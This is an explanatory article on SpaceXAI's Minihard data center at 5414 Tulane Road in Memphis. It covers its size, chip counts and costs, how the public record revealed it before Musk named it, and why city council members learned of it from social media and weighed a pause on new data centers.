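# Minihard, the fourth SpaceXAI data center that led Memphis to consider a one-year pause

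## SpaceXAI and its three earlier data centers around Memphis

Minihard is a SpaceXAI data center at 5414 Tulane Road in Memphis, Tennessee, near the Mississippi state line. Elon Musk founded SpaceXAI as xAI, an artificial intelligence company, and his rocket company, SpaceX, bought it in February 2026. Musk made Minihard's name public on July 29, 2026, and members of the Memphis City Council said they had learned of the building from social media. The council had not voted on the project, because planning staff issue building permits in Memphis. Residents near the company's gas turbines, just over the state line, were already suing over the noise. On August 18 the council gave first approval to a one-year pause on new data centers. In October it rejected an 18-month moratorium and chose a 135-day pause on new applications, according to Baxtel's *xAI*, an entry in an industry directory.

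Three other SpaceXAI data centers in the area came first: Colossus 1, in a former appliance factory in South Memphis; Macrohard, next door to Minihard; and Macroharder, in a former warehouse in Southaven, Mississippi. The public learned of them piecemeal, from announcements, land records and Musk's posts.

### What an AI data center is

An AI data center is a building, often as large as a warehouse, that holds racks of servers and the equipment to power and cool them. The servers use graphics processing units, or GPUs, which first became popular for video games and which companies now use to train and run AI models. A GPU under heavy load can draw several hundred watts, according to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, and nearly all of that electricity turns into heat that the building must remove.

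Megawatts (MW) and gigawatts measure the rate at which a site uses electricity. A megawatt is one million watts, and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts. Scientific American puts the company's Southaven power plant at about 1,775 MW in July 2026, enough for more than 1.4 million homes, or roughly 790 homes per megawatt.

Published power figures for the same data center often differ because some cover only the computers (IT power), while others include cooling and other overhead (total facility power). Power Usage Effectiveness is the ratio of total facility power to IT power.

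Chip counts are also hard to compare across sites, because Nvidia's newer GPUs do much more work than its older ones. Most of the chips in Colossus 1 were H100s and H200s, while Colossus 2 uses the later GB200 and GB300. Analysts therefore convert the counts into "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s that would supply the same computing capacity. For the Memphis sites, they usually count one GB200 or GB300 as about two and a half H100s.

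### From xAI to SpaceXAI

Musk founded xAI, best known for its chatbot Grok, in 2023. The company acquired X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025. SpaceX then acquired xAI effective February 2, 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), one of the documents for its share sale. Musk controlled both companies in each deal.

SpaceX's AI business is now called SpaceXAI, but SpaceX's filings still call the subsidiary xAI, and local property records use the names of affiliates. CTC Properties bought land on Tulane Road, and MZX Tech owns the power plant site in Southaven.

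SpaceX first sold shares to the public in June 2026. It raised $75 billion, according to Scientific American, which matches the 555,555,555 shares it offered at an expected $135 each. Data centers were among the main uses for the money. In the *S-1/A*, an earlier version of its prospectus, SpaceX listed expanding its AI computing first among its planned uses of the proceeds. Its AI segment had capital expenditures of $7.7 billion in the first three months of 2026, compared with $2.4 billion for rockets and satellite internet combined. The AI segment had an operating loss of about $2.5 billion that quarter, on revenue of $818 million.

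The company's name may change again. On October 4, 2026, a user on X asked Musk about renaming SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI, after President Trump had urged people to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Musk replied that the company would make the change but gave no timetable, according to KSL's *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI*, a Reuters story.

### Colossus 1

The first data center is in a former Electrolux appliance factory on Paul R. Lowry Road, in an industrial park in South Memphis. The building covers 785,000 square feet on a 217-acre site, according to CoStar News' *Musk's rocket firm buys Memphis data center for AI projects* (2026). Musk has said that the company looked for a vacant factory after hearing that a new data center could take up to two years to build. It reportedly considered eight places around the country.

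Fortune (2024) reported on June 18, 2024, that Musk had selected Memphis, but construction had already begun. *Colossus 1*, a profile that the research group Epoch AI compiled from satellite images, company statements and regulatory filings, dates the start of construction to April 24, when a new road appeared on the site. According to the profile, 100,000 H100s were running by September 2, 131 days later. SpaceX says it brought that first cluster online in 122 days.

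The company kept adding chips to the same building. By February 2025 it held 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s. In July, the addition of 30,000 GB200 GPUs brought it to an estimated 276,000 H100-equivalents and 340 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's estimate of its IT power fell to 268 MW in September, while workers were replacing air-cooled chillers with large cooling towers, and returned to 340 MW in November.

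The company rented the property for its first two years there. An affiliate of SpaceX then bought it for $185 million from Phoenix Investors, a Milwaukee firm that renovates industrial buildings. CoStar News found the sale in public records in May 2026.

### Macrohard, the first building of Colossus 2

The company added its second site in early 2025. The Greater Memphis Chamber, the region's main economic development organization, announced that xAI had bought a one-million-square-foot property in "Southwest Memphis", but gave no street address. The Memphis television station WREG used property records to identify the site as several parcels in the 5400 block of Tulane Road, in the Whitehaven neighborhood, which CTC Properties had bought that same day for almost $80 million.

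Surrett and Hardiman, of the local news outlet The Daily Memphian, reported in *XAI building new data center in Whitehaven* that the site was a few hundred yards from a gas-fired plant of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal utility that supplies Memphis. In *What Elon Musk said about xAI's second Memphis data center*, Hardiman reported that Musk had confirmed in a post on X that the site could use a gigawatt of electricity or more. Hardiman's next article, *XAI's second data center to come online within weeks*, described a call shortly before the first computers came online, in which a company representative took questions from local reporters only "on background", meaning that they would not name the speaker.

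The building is at 5420 Tulane Road. Musk nicknamed it Macrohard, a name SpaceX also uses for a software platform meant to operate computers the way office workers do.

SpaceX and Epoch AI have both published figures for the growth of Colossus 2. Those figures are compared here with the first cluster of Colossus 1.

| Cluster | Chips, per SpaceX | Company's "compute power" | Time to bring online | IT power of the whole site, per Epoch AI |
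|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, first | about 100,000 H100 | about 130 MW | 122 days | 139 MW (September 2024) |
| Colossus 2, first | about 110,000 GB200 | about 210 MW | 91 days | 239 MW (October 2025) |
| Colossus 2, second | 110,000 GB300 | 220 MW | 64 days | 490 MW (April 2026) |
| Colossus 2, next phase | at least 220,000 GB300 | over 400 MW | not given | 946 MW (June 2026) |

The estimates for the second site come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. They are about 14 percent higher than the company's totals for the first two clusters because they measure IT power, which covers all the computing equipment, while Epoch AI takes "compute power" to mean the GPU servers alone. In its June prospectus, SpaceX had described the last phase as still to come, but Epoch AI concluded from the cooling equipment and turbines visible on June 15 that the company had finished it.

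None of these rows gives a figure for Macrohard alone. In April 2026, when two clusters were running, Epoch AI saw one working array of dry coolers and another about half built beside what it calls Building 1, and one barely started at Building 2. This suggests the first 220,000 chips are in Macrohard and most of the next 220,000 went into the Southaven warehouse. SpaceX has not published the split.

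### Macroharder

xAI bought its third building, next to Colossus 2 in Southaven, without announcing it in advance. The technology news site The Information reported the purchase on December 30, 2025, citing property records and an unnamed source. Musk posted about it on X the same day and said it would take the company's computing capacity to almost 2 gigawatts. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Buys Building to Expand ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2025) covered both the report and the post.

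William Jerome, a Southaven alderman, told Scientific American that he signed a nondisclosure agreement a few days before the project became public. The agreement barred him from discussing the project until the company announced it.

The formal announcement of the project followed on January 8, 2026, nine days after Musk's post. In *Tech leader xAI investing more than $20 billion in Southaven* (2026), a release from the Mississippi Governor's Office, Governor Tate Reeves called it the largest economic development project in the state's history. The state exempted the company's computing equipment and software from sales and use tax, and the city and county agreed to take negotiated fees in lieu of taxes. The name is spelled MACROHARDRR in the release, while other writers use Macrohardrr or Macroharder.

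The company bought and refitted the building, a former warehouse of 810,000 square feet. In January it expected to begin operations there in February 2026. Epoch AI's observations suggest a later start, if its Building 2 is the Southaven warehouse. The cooling array was only beginning to go up in April, and the extra capacity appeared by mid-June.

Reaching Musk's figure of 2 gigawatts has also taken longer than his post implied. Epoch AI's estimates for the two Colossus sites add up to about 1.29 gigawatts of IT power in June 2026. Its projection for early 2027 raises the total to about 1.87 gigawatts, but depends on a further building, which it calls Building 3. These totals are only loosely comparable with Musk's figure, since he did not say whether he meant IT power or the sites' total power draw.

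### Who uses the computers

The company built the sites to train and run Grok, and it now rents much of the capacity to a competitor. On May 6, 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced it would use all of Colossus 1. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) put the capacity at more than 300 MW, and Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* put it at over 220,000 GPUs. Grok training had moved to Colossus 2, and SpaceX said in June that it was training the next version, Grok-5, there.

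According to the prospectus, the arrangement was larger than that. Anthropic's agreements cover about 325,000 GPUs across both sites, for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in the first two months. Scientific American calculates a total of more than $40 billion, but Anthropic would pay that only if the agreements run to the end, and either side can end them on 90 days' notice after the first three months. The newsletter robonomics, in *SpaceX*, subtracted the chips in Colossus 1 from the 325,000 and estimated that Anthropic has about 95,000 GPUs in Colossus 2, a little over a fifth of the number there in June.

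Epoch AI also lists SpaceXAI itself and Cursor as users of Colossus 2. Cursor makes AI software for programmers, and SpaceX has an option to buy the company. The robonomics analysis describes a deal with Google for 110,000 GPUs at $920 million a month. Epoch AI's list, which dates from August, does not include Google.

These contracts partly explain the speed of building. Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy data, told Scientific American that AI data centers can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. Anthropic's payments are roughly twice that, about $25 million a year per megawatt, based on the robonomics estimate of the power involved. Opening a building of several hundred megawatts a few months early can therefore bring in billions of dollars more, provided the customers stay.

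### Fourth, third or "Building 3"

Musk counts each building in the Memphis metropolitan area as a separate data center. In the January release, he called the Southaven warehouse the company's "third massive data center in the greater Memphis area", which makes Minihard the fourth. Local and trade reporters count the same way. Hardiman (2025), in *XAI buys building for 3rd Memphis-area data center in Southaven*, calls Macroharder the third, and Cleanroom Technology's *Musk confirms fourth SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis* calls Minihard the fourth.

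Minihard is the third SpaceXAI data center in Memphis itself, after Colossus 1 and Macrohard. Macroharder is in Southaven, Mississippi. The city count is the relevant one for the Memphis city council, because its ordinances don't apply in Southaven.

SpaceX's prospectus groups the buildings differently again, into only two sites. "COLOSSUS" is on Paul R. Lowry Road, and "COLOSSUS II" includes the company's data centers in both Memphis and Southaven. By that definition, Minihard is an addition to the second site. Epoch AI similarly has a single entry for Colossus 2, with numbered buildings within it. It does not use the name Minihard, but its Building 3 is very probably the same structure, because satellite images from June 2026 showed a half-finished roof, which fits a new building but not a warehouse that the company had bought ready-made. Two commercial directories, Baxtel's *xAI* and Data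 Center Map's *5414 Tulane Road*, list the fourth building separately under its own address.

Because of this, "Colossus 2" can mean one building or several. Scientific American uses it for the Whitehaven data center and counts Macroharder as a separate, third data center. Epoch AI's figure of 946 MW covers the whole complex on both sides of the state line and is about twice the figure for Macrohard alone.

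The count was also accurate only for the summer of 2026. In September, The Daily Memphian's *SpaceXAI planning data center on land bought from Southaven* described plans for another building beside "three other known nearby data centers". That number excludes Colossus 1 because it is elsewhere in the city. In November, Musk confirmed two more sites under development at Colossus 2, according to The Daily Memphian's *Musk confirms two additional sites near Macrohard data center*.

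## The fourth building at 5414 Tulane Road

Minihard is the first Memphis-area data center that SpaceXAI has built from the ground up. The earlier three are in converted industrial buildings. Macrohard, for example, was an empty warehouse, according to the Daily Memphian's *Colossus*. *Elon Is Doing It Again*, a SemiAnalysis article by Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), estimates that Minihard took about five months to build. The company finished the structure in 2026, and Musk expected the next 220,000 chips at Colossus 2 to start running around the beginning of October.

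### The structure and its site

The building has four stories, is about 75 feet high and has roughly 312,000 square feet of floor space, according to the permit application summarized in Teslarati's *Elon Musk’s xAI plans $659M expansion at Memphis supercomputer site*. The application listed a cost of about $659 million and did not include the building's function.

If the four floors are the same size, each has about 78,000 square feet, so the building covers around 1.8 acres, or a little over 2 percent of the 79-acre parcel. Much of a data center's equipment stands outdoors, including the long rows of fans that release its heat, and the parcel has ample room for it. The stories average almost 19 feet high, much taller than those of an ordinary office building.

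Minihard is about a quarter of a mile from Macrohard. Macroharder, across the state line, is 0.41 miles away according to Data Center Map and 0.56 miles according to Baxtel, probably because the directories placed their map pins differently. Colossus 1 is nearly eight miles away.

The landowner is probably CTC Properties, the affiliate that bought the Macrohard site in 2025. WREG placed that purchase in the 5400 block of Tulane Road, and Bisnow's *Elon Musk’s xAI Pays $80M For Memphis Data Center Site* reported that it included three parcels. The number 5414 is in that block and falls between the two addresses given for the existing data center next door, 5400 in Data Center Map and 5420 in The Daily Memphian. But neither account of the sale mentions 5414 or a 79-acre parcel, so the landowner's identity is an inference from the address.

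The applicant's legal name is also uncertain. Teslarati and Data Center Map both identify it only as xAI, although the company usually holds its property through affiliates. Neither gives the land's zoning.

### 220,000 chips in a smaller building

On July 29, Musk replied to an X user who had posted drone footage of the construction. He wrote that Minihard would have the same 220,000 GB300s as Macroharder, "but in an improved, much denser configuration" (quoted in Larkin, 2026, *SpaceX Removing Gas Turbines from Mississippi Data Center*). He also said that both buildings would use "800gig NICs", network interface cards that connect servers to the network and can carry 800 gigabits of data per second. Fast connections matter in AI training because thousands of chips work on the same model and must constantly exchange results.

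Musk cites the same number of the same chip for both buildings, so they are easy to compare. The last row of this table assumes 2 kilowatts per chip, based on SpaceX's figures for an earlier cluster (220 MW for 110,000 GB300s).

| | Minihard | Macroharder |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 312,000 sq ft | 810,000 sq ft |
| GB300s, per Musk | 220,000 | 220,000 |
| GB300s per 1,000 sq ft | 705 | 272 |
| Floor area per GB300 | 1.4 sq ft | 3.7 sq ft |
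| Computing power per sq ft | about 1,400 watts | about 540 watts |

Minihard therefore has about 2.6 times as many chips per square foot as Macroharder and must remove about 2.6 times as much heat per square foot.

The ratio uses each building's whole floor area, including corridors, electrical rooms and offices, so it doesn't measure how closely the racks stand together. The company bought Macroharder as a finished warehouse but could size Minihard to fit the equipment, so part of the difference may be unused space in Macroharder.

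Macrohard's density is less certain. Musk said in September that Colossus 2 already had 550,000 chips, before any were installed in Minihard. If 220,000 are in Macroharder and the rest are in Macrohard, Macrohard has 330,000 in about a million square feet, or 330 per 1,000 square feet. Minihard would have about twice that density. This fits a report by the Russian technology site iXBT.com (2026) that Sawyer Merritt, an investor and blogger who follows Musk's companies, wrote that Minihard's equipment would be packed much more tightly than in the other two buildings of its kind, which would reduce the area of the complex.

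### The permit value and the cost of the chips

The $659 million on the permit is a construction cost. A building permit authorizes work on a structure, while servers are equipment that a company buys separately. The figure is also too small to include the chips. Divided among 220,000 GB300s, it would come to about $3,000 each, and they cost many times that.

Merritt valued the batch of 220,000 chips at more than $15 billion, or at least $68,000 per chip. On that estimate, the chips cost about 23 times as much as the building. His figure is rough, since he valued two later batches of the same size at about $15 billion each but all three together at just over $40 billion, or a little over $60,000 per chip on average.

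Epoch AI's estimate of the capital cost of Colossus 2 rose by $17.2 billion between April and June 2026, when, by its account, SpaceX added at least 220,000 GB300s there. That is about $78,000 per chip, which should be higher than Merritt's figure because it covers the whole site, not just the chips. Adding the permit value to Merritt's $15 billion gives about $15.7 billion for Minihard, within 10 percent of Epoch AI's figure for a similar expansion. SpaceX has not published a total, but $15 billion to $18 billion is a reasonable estimate.

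The $659 million permit value is high for a building alone, at about $2,100 per square foot. SpaceX paid less than $240 per square foot for the old Electrolux factory, including land. A new four-story building should cost more than a used factory, but the size of the gap suggests that the permit value includes some of the electrical and cooling systems. Teslarati's summary has no breakdown.

### Epoch AI's estimates for Building 3

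An image that Epoch AI dates to June 15, 2026, shows Building 3 with a half-finished roof. In the August 12 version of its profile, Epoch AI projected that the company would finish the building on February 25, 2027. It projected that the complex would then grow from 946 to 1,531 MW of IT power and from 1.11 million to 1.82 million H100-equivalents of computing capacity.

Building 3 is almost certainly Minihard. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that on June 23 they told their clients about a new building under construction at Colossus 2, which they say is "now publicly known as 'MiniHard'". The image of the half-finished roof dates from eight days earlier, and Epoch AI mentions no other new building there that month.

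Epoch AI based its 2027 figures mainly on cooling and power equipment. In June it estimated that the site's cooling equipment could support about 850 MW. It expected from building plans that the company would finish the cooling structures already under way and add three more arrays of dry coolers, large banks of fans like those beside the first two buildings. Together these would add about 540 MW, for a total of about 1,390 MW. That is 141 MW short of the projected IT power, and Epoch AI assumed mobile coolers could make up the difference.

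The profile projects a larger increase for Building 3 than 220,000 chips would require, based on the two previous expansions. The amounts below are the differences between its successive totals.

| Expansion | GB300s added | IT power added | H100-equivalents added | Capital cost added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second cluster, April 2026 | 110,000 | 251 MW | 278,000 | $9.5 billion |
| Next phase, June 2026 | at least 220,000 | 456 MW | 556,000 | $17.2 billion |
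| Building 3, projected for February 2027 | not given | 585 MW | 712,000 | $22.2 billion |

At the same ratio of H100-equivalents to chips, the last row corresponds to about 282,000 GB300s, 28 percent more than the 220,000 Musk announced for Minihard. With 220,000, the building would add about as much as the June expansion did and bring the complex to roughly 1,400 MW. Epoch AI expects the permanent cooling equipment to handle nearly the same amount, 1,390 MW, so the extra 28 percent may reflect its assumption about mobile coolers more than anything known about the building.

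Musk's later figures make the projection partly out of date. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (2026) reported that he said on September 25 that Colossus 2 had 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s. The total of 550,000 is 110,000 more than the minimum Epoch AI used for June. Another 220,000 in Minihard would make 770,000, or about 1.95 million H100-equivalents at Epoch AI's usual ratio. The complex would then have passed the level projected for February 2027 several months early, and it would need around 1,650 MW of IT power, more than Epoch AI expected the site could support. These totals depend on Musk's counts being accurate and on all the chips running at once.

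They also help identify which chips are meant for Minihard. Musk's count supports Epoch AI's view that SpaceX had finished the "next phase" in its prospectus by June. Colossus 2 already had more than enough GB300s in September to include that phase, and Musk listed the coming 220,000 separately. Larkin took the phase to be the new building, which is understandable because both involved 220,000 GB300s.

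### Planned, built or operational

Published descriptions of the building's status conflict, mostly because some are out of date. Data Center Map lists 5414 Tulane Road as "Planned", but the latest event in its entry is the permit application of March 2026. Baxtel once had an entry for the same address under the name "Colossus 2 Bldg2", planned for 2028. Its newer entry, under the name Minihard, describes a fully operational data center built in 2026. (Baxtel's "Bldg2" is Epoch AI's Building 3, as Epoch AI counts the Southaven warehouse too.)

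The summer reports are harder to reconcile because they appeared within weeks of each other. On July 30, Hardiman (2026), in *SpaceXAI has built another Memphis data center*, treated the building as finished. Larkin wrote four days later that the company was preparing to construct it, and Cleanroom Technology reported that Musk had confirmed "plans" for it. The drone footage that prompted Musk's post showed the building under construction, so it was neither finished, as Hardiman's headline said, nor only planned, as the other two reports implied. Musk used the future tense for the chips.

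By late September the company was ready to start using the building. Musk said on September 25 that 220,000 GB300s would start operating the following week, with another 220,000 in November and possibly 220,000 more in December. He did not say where, but Merritt placed the first batch in Minihard. The later batches were probably meant for other sites. In November, Baxtel reported that Musk had announced two more sites in Southaven, for about 420,000 GB300s in all, to be running by the end of the year. That is close to the 440,000 in his November and December batches, which leaves the first batch for Minihard.

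The schedule is fast but plausible. Fifteen weeks passed between the image of the half-finished roof and the week Musk gave for the first chips. SpaceX says it brought the two previous clusters at Colossus 2 online in 91 and 64 days, so at that pace it could have finished the roof and then installed at least some of the servers. Knuhtsen and colleagues reported on November 3 that construction was complete, almost four months before the date Epoch AI had projected.

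As of late 2026, Minihard is a finished building and is very probably in use, but the evidence that it is fully operating is weaker. Musk's September statement was a forecast, and Baxtel's entry lists neither a source nor the number of chips running. A data center can also open in stages, as Colossus 1 did. None of these accounts includes a measurement of Minihard's power use, which would show how much of it is running.

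### Who will use it

SpaceX has not said publicly which customer will use the building. Its contracts and filings generally refer to Colossus 2 as a whole, and the company can move work between buildings. According to a prospectus passage quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceXAI and Anthropic already use Colossus 2, so either could use Minihard.

Google is another candidate. Its agreement with SpaceX runs from October 2026 to June 2029, according to Wccftech, and either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. The start date coincides with Minihard's expected opening, and the 110,000 GPUs in the deal would fill half the building. But in September, Colossus 2 had 110,000 more chips than the minimum for June, and Google could use those equally well.

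Google has agreed to pay $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs. At that price, renting out all of Minihard would bring in about $1.84 billion a month. In a little over eight months, the total rent would equal Merritt's estimate of the chips' cost, before electricity, staff and other expenses. SpaceX may not get that price for every chip, and any it keeps for Grok would earn no rent.

A smaller customer, the AI company Reflection, agreed to pay $150 million a month, or $6.3 billion in total, for GB300s at Colossus 2, according to Saleem in *SpaceX Rented Out Colossus 1 Over Its ‘Mish-Mash’ Of GPUs*. Payments were due to begin in July, before Minihard was ready, so Reflection's first chips must be in one of the older buildings.

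## What the public record showed before the announcement

The Daily Memphian reported on the building's permit application 148 days before Musk named Minihard on July 29, 2026. Reporters published the address, size and cost in March, but they could not say what the building was for because the company had not disclosed it.

The earliest relevant record is the land sale. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, an analyst's guide to the company's sites from late June 2026, lists 5414 Tulane Road among three properties that CTC bought for $79.9 million on February 26, 2025. The other two were 5408 and 5420, where Macrohard stands. This confirms that an affiliate of the company owns the land under Minihard. WREG reported a later transfer date, a Friday in March, but deeds often reach the public register some days after a sale. Epoch AI saw land clearing next to the warehouse in a satellite image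 from February 28.

### The March permit application

The company applied to the Memphis and Shelby County Division of Planning and Development for the permit. Teslarati credits the Memphis Business Journal with the first report. The Daily Memphian's *XAI files $659 million building permit* (2026) appeared on March 3. The trade publication Data Center Dynamics followed with the details that most later accounts repeat, including the 79-acre parcel. Measured AI gives almost the same acreage, 78.6, for the Macrohard site, so the two buildings may share one parcel.

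One day after The Daily Memphian's report, Oladimeji (2026) called the building a data center in *Elon Musk’s xAI to Spend $659M on New Memphis Data Center Facility* and connected it to the company's goal of a million GPUs, but cited no source for the building's use. Data Center Map also listed it as a data center, but noted that the company had not disclosed its function.

The guess was reasonable because the building was large, expensive and next door to Macrohard, but data center complexes also need big support buildings. Measured AI lists three chiller plants and several electrical buildings on the Macrohard property, and a substation in a 16,000-square-foot building at 5408 Tulane Road. The new building would have almost 20 times the floor area of that substation, so it was less likely to be only a support building, though that was still possible.

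At a White House event, SpaceX president Gwynne Shotwell said that xAI would develop 1.2 gigawatts of power for its supercomputer on the state line, and would do so "for every additional data center as well". Teslarati quoted her in its article on the permit. Shotwell clearly expected more data centers, but in the quoted remarks she mentioned only one under construction and did not refer to the permit.

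The permit application was the only public record of the building on Tulane Road. The public had learned much more about Macroharder at a similar stage, from the January release by the Mississippi Governor's Office.

### The sentence in the share prospectus

Within about three months of the permit reports, SpaceX told investors in the first amendment to its registration statement that "once fully operational, the next phase of expansion at COLOSSUS II" would add at least 220,000 GB300s and over 400 MW of compute power. The sentence gives no building, address or date. The amendment mentions a May 2026 change to a credit facility, so it must have appeared between then and June 3, the date of the second amendment according to SpaceX's *Free Writing Prospectus* (2026), a supplementary notice to investors.

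Larkin wrote in the trade publication Broadband Breakfast that SpaceX was "likely referring to the new data center facility in Memphis". Epoch AI thinks the company had completed that phase by June 15, which would rule out Minihard. If Larkin is right, investors learned the building's computing capacity about two months before Memphis residents did.

There is a good case for Larkin's reading. The 220,000 GB300s that Musk later announced for Minihard would need about 440 MW, which fits "over 400". The company had applied for the permit before it published the sentence, and SpaceX wrote about the expansion in the future tense. ServerNews' *SpaceX/xAI построит четвёртый ЦОД в Мемфисе и избавится от «нелегальных» газовых турбин* (2026), a Russian summary of a Data Center Dynamics report, mentions the prospectus figures when describing Minihard, but does not say they describe the same chips.

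The dates fit Epoch AI's reading better. On June 15 Minihard had only half a roof, so any capacity running then must have been in another building.

The June image shows that the complex had enough cooling and power equipment for most of the expansion, but it does not show that the chips were running. Epoch AI calculated that the visible cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power and the turbines about 900 MW. Both figures are below its estimate of 946 MW, which it reached by assuming that SpaceX had installed the chips described in the prospectus.

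The timing is also tight. SpaceX still described the phase as a future one in its June prospectus, and the second amendment came only 12 days before the image. The previous cluster had taken 64 days, so for Epoch AI to be right, much of the equipment must have been in place when SpaceX filed the document. The phrase "once fully operational" allows for that, since it could describe a phase already partly running. Larkin's quotation starts after that phrase, so her readers could not see that possibility.

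Musk's chip counts are stronger evidence. In the prospectus, SpaceX counted only 110,000 GB300s as online at Colossus 2. On July 29, Musk gave a figure of 220,000 for Macroharder alone. So at least 110,000 more had to go into Macroharder, which was ready long before Minihard, after SpaceX compiled the prospectus figures. If the "next phase" was Minihard, SpaceX left those chips out of a document meant to show investors how fast it was growing. It is much more likely that the phase included them.

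Measured AI also listed about 350,000 GPUs in Macrohard and 200,000 in Macroharder in late June, 550,000 in total. Musk gave the same total in September. The match is only modest support for that figure, because Measured AI's power figures for the two buildings add up to about 700 MW, too little for that many chips. Some of its numbers may be for different dates, or include chips SpaceXAI had not yet switched on.

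The company's reported power totals support the same conclusion. SpaceX reported about 1.0 gigawatt of compute power at the two Colossus sites in its prospectus. The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs* reports that the company's next quarterly report listed 1.4 gigawatts. The 0.4-gigawatt increase equals the size of the planned phase, and SpaceX reported it in the summer, when Minihard was still under construction.

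The match could be partly a coincidence. Colossus 1 had a little over 300 MW, and the two clusters that SpaceX listed as complete at Colossus 2 together had 430 MW. That makes about 730 MW, so the 1.0 gigawatt in the prospectus probably included some of the next phase. Adding all of that phase to the 730 MW would give a little over 1.1 gigawatts, which is less than the later total of 1.4. SpaceX may have calculated the later total differently, for example by including cooling.

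The surrounding text of the prospectus also suggests that the disputed sentence refers to existing buildings. Just before it, SpaceX wrote that the second cluster showed its ability to "rapidly scale our facilities once built", and contrasted its speed with an industry benchmark of about two years to build a 100 MW data center from scratch. The company did not mention a new four-story building going up next to Macrohard, which would have been a natural example.

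The evidence makes it very likely that the next phase was mainly Macroharder. The prospectus described Colossus 2 as growing quickly but probably did not mention the fourth building.

### Satellite images and analysts' reports

The building was visible from above by June. Epoch AI's notes on an image from April 6, ten weeks before the one with the half-finished roof, do not mention a third building. Measured AI describes Minihard's structure as a pre-engineered metal building. A factory makes the frame for this type of building in parts and workers assemble it on site, which helps explain the speed of construction.

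The public may not have been able to learn from an image on the day it was taken. Epoch AI updated its profile on August 12, two weeks after Musk's post, and does not say when it first published the note about the roof. Knuhtsen and colleagues shared their June 23 note only with paying clients and did not describe it publicly until November.

Measured AI came closest to a full public description. It gave the exact floor area, 312,365 square feet, and found a permit for a 131,040-square-foot expansion that the March reports had not mentioned, which would make the building about 42 percent larger. But the guide classed the building as part of Macrohard's "supporting build", together with battery pads, and counted only three data centers in the area. It also stated that every site in the cluster was a converted industrial building.

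Measured AI had studied the company's land, permits and contracts in detail, but about a month before Musk's post it had not recognized the fourth data center. This is good evidence that the permit records revealed little about the building's use.

### Musk's reply and the first reports

Musk announced Minihard on July 29 in a reply to an X user's drone footage. ServerNews credits the image to S. E. Robinson, Jr. The reply began "To the right is Minihard" and went on to list chips, which established the building's purpose.

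The name and the plan for a denser layout were also new. Musk did not give an address, cost, power figure, opening date or customer. Readers had to infer that the footage showed the building from the March application, but this was easy because the application was also for a large new building beside Macrohard.

Hardiman reported the news in The Daily Memphian at 1:11 p.m. on July 30. The article's summary said only that Musk "appeared to acknowledge" the new data center. Larkin and ServerNews followed on August 3. Both cited the permit, the prospectus and Musk's reply, but no company announcement of the building.

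### What a reader could have known, and when

The table lists the disclosures in order, with the people who could have seen each one at the time.

| Date | Record or event | New information about the fourth building | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 26, 2025 | CTC buys three Tulane Road properties | Owner of the land | Anyone who checked property records |
| March 3, 2026 | Reports of the permit application | Address, size and cost | The public |
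| May or early June | SpaceX's prospectus | Probably none | The public |
| June 15 | Satellite image | Half-finished roof | People with access to recent images |
| June 23 | Note from Knuhtsen and colleagues | Construction under way | Paying clients |
| Late June | Measured AI's guide | Exact floor area and a permitted expansion | The newsletter's readers |
| July 29 | Musk's reply on X | Name, use and planned chips | The public |
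| July 30 | Hardiman's article | First report in The Daily Memphian under the name Minihard | The newspaper's readers |

In March, the public record showed that Musk's company wanted to put up a very large building next to Macrohard. A reader could have suspected that it was a data center and asked the company or the planning office, but the record did not establish the building's use.

By the end of June the suspicion should have been stronger, because recent satellite images would have shown that construction was well advanced and the prospectus showed how quickly the company was adding chips nearby. A reader could easily have made Larkin's mistake of assigning the prospectus's 220,000 chips to the new building, which would have given the right number for Minihard, but only by coincidence.

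By July 30, Musk's reply and the March reports had shown what the building was for, where it stood and which chips it would hold. The opening date and the power supply were still unclear.

Some later accounts date the announcement to August. *xAI Builds 'Minihard' Data Center in Tennessee, Adds 220K GB300 GPUs* (2026), by Basenor, a seller of Tesla accessories, describes the building as newly revealed in a company presentation. Its source was a clip that Sawyer Merritt posted on August 12, two weeks after Musk's reply. The article also places Macroharder in Tennessee, but it is in Mississippi.

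The Daily Memphian was already counting Minihard in early August, when Hardiman wrote in *SpaceXAI could have a lot more data centers this time next year*, after SpaceX's earnings call, that the company "operates four data centers in the Mid-South". The count was right, but Minihard was not yet operating. The city council first voted on a pause on August 18, which was 20 days after Musk's reply and 168 days after The Daily Memphian reported on the permit application.

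## How council members learned of it and why no council vote was needed

SpaceXAI did not need the Memphis City Council's approval for Minihard because it built on private land in an industrial district, where city-county staff decide on building permits. Council member JB Smiley Jr. told his colleagues on August 18, 2026, that he had learned of the building from social media. "Not only did the council not know," he said, but residents had not known either (Wittenberg, 2026, *Memphis weighs data center moratorium in city Musk’s xAI calls ‘home’*). Smiley said this was why he had proposed the one-year pause.

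### What officials have said about when they knew

The news site Word In Black also reports that Smiley found out only after Musk had announced the building. The day before the council met, the Memphis Flyer quoted a statement by State Representative Justin Pearson saying SpaceXAI had built it "right under our noses". Pearson, whose district includes the Boxtown neighborhood near Colossus 1, was then running for Congress and had long been one of the company's main local critics.

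Whether Smiley's claim is true depends on what he meant by knowing. The Daily Memphian had reported the permit application in March, so council members who followed local news could have known about the building, though not its purpose. If he meant that nobody had told the council about a fourth data center, nothing on the public record contradicts him. He spoke for the whole council, but no other member appears to have said publicly when they first heard of it.

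Mayor Paul Young, the planning division, MLGW (the city-owned utility) and the Greater Memphis Chamber are not known to have said publicly when they learned of Minihard. Their remarks from the period are about data centers in general or the company's earlier projects.

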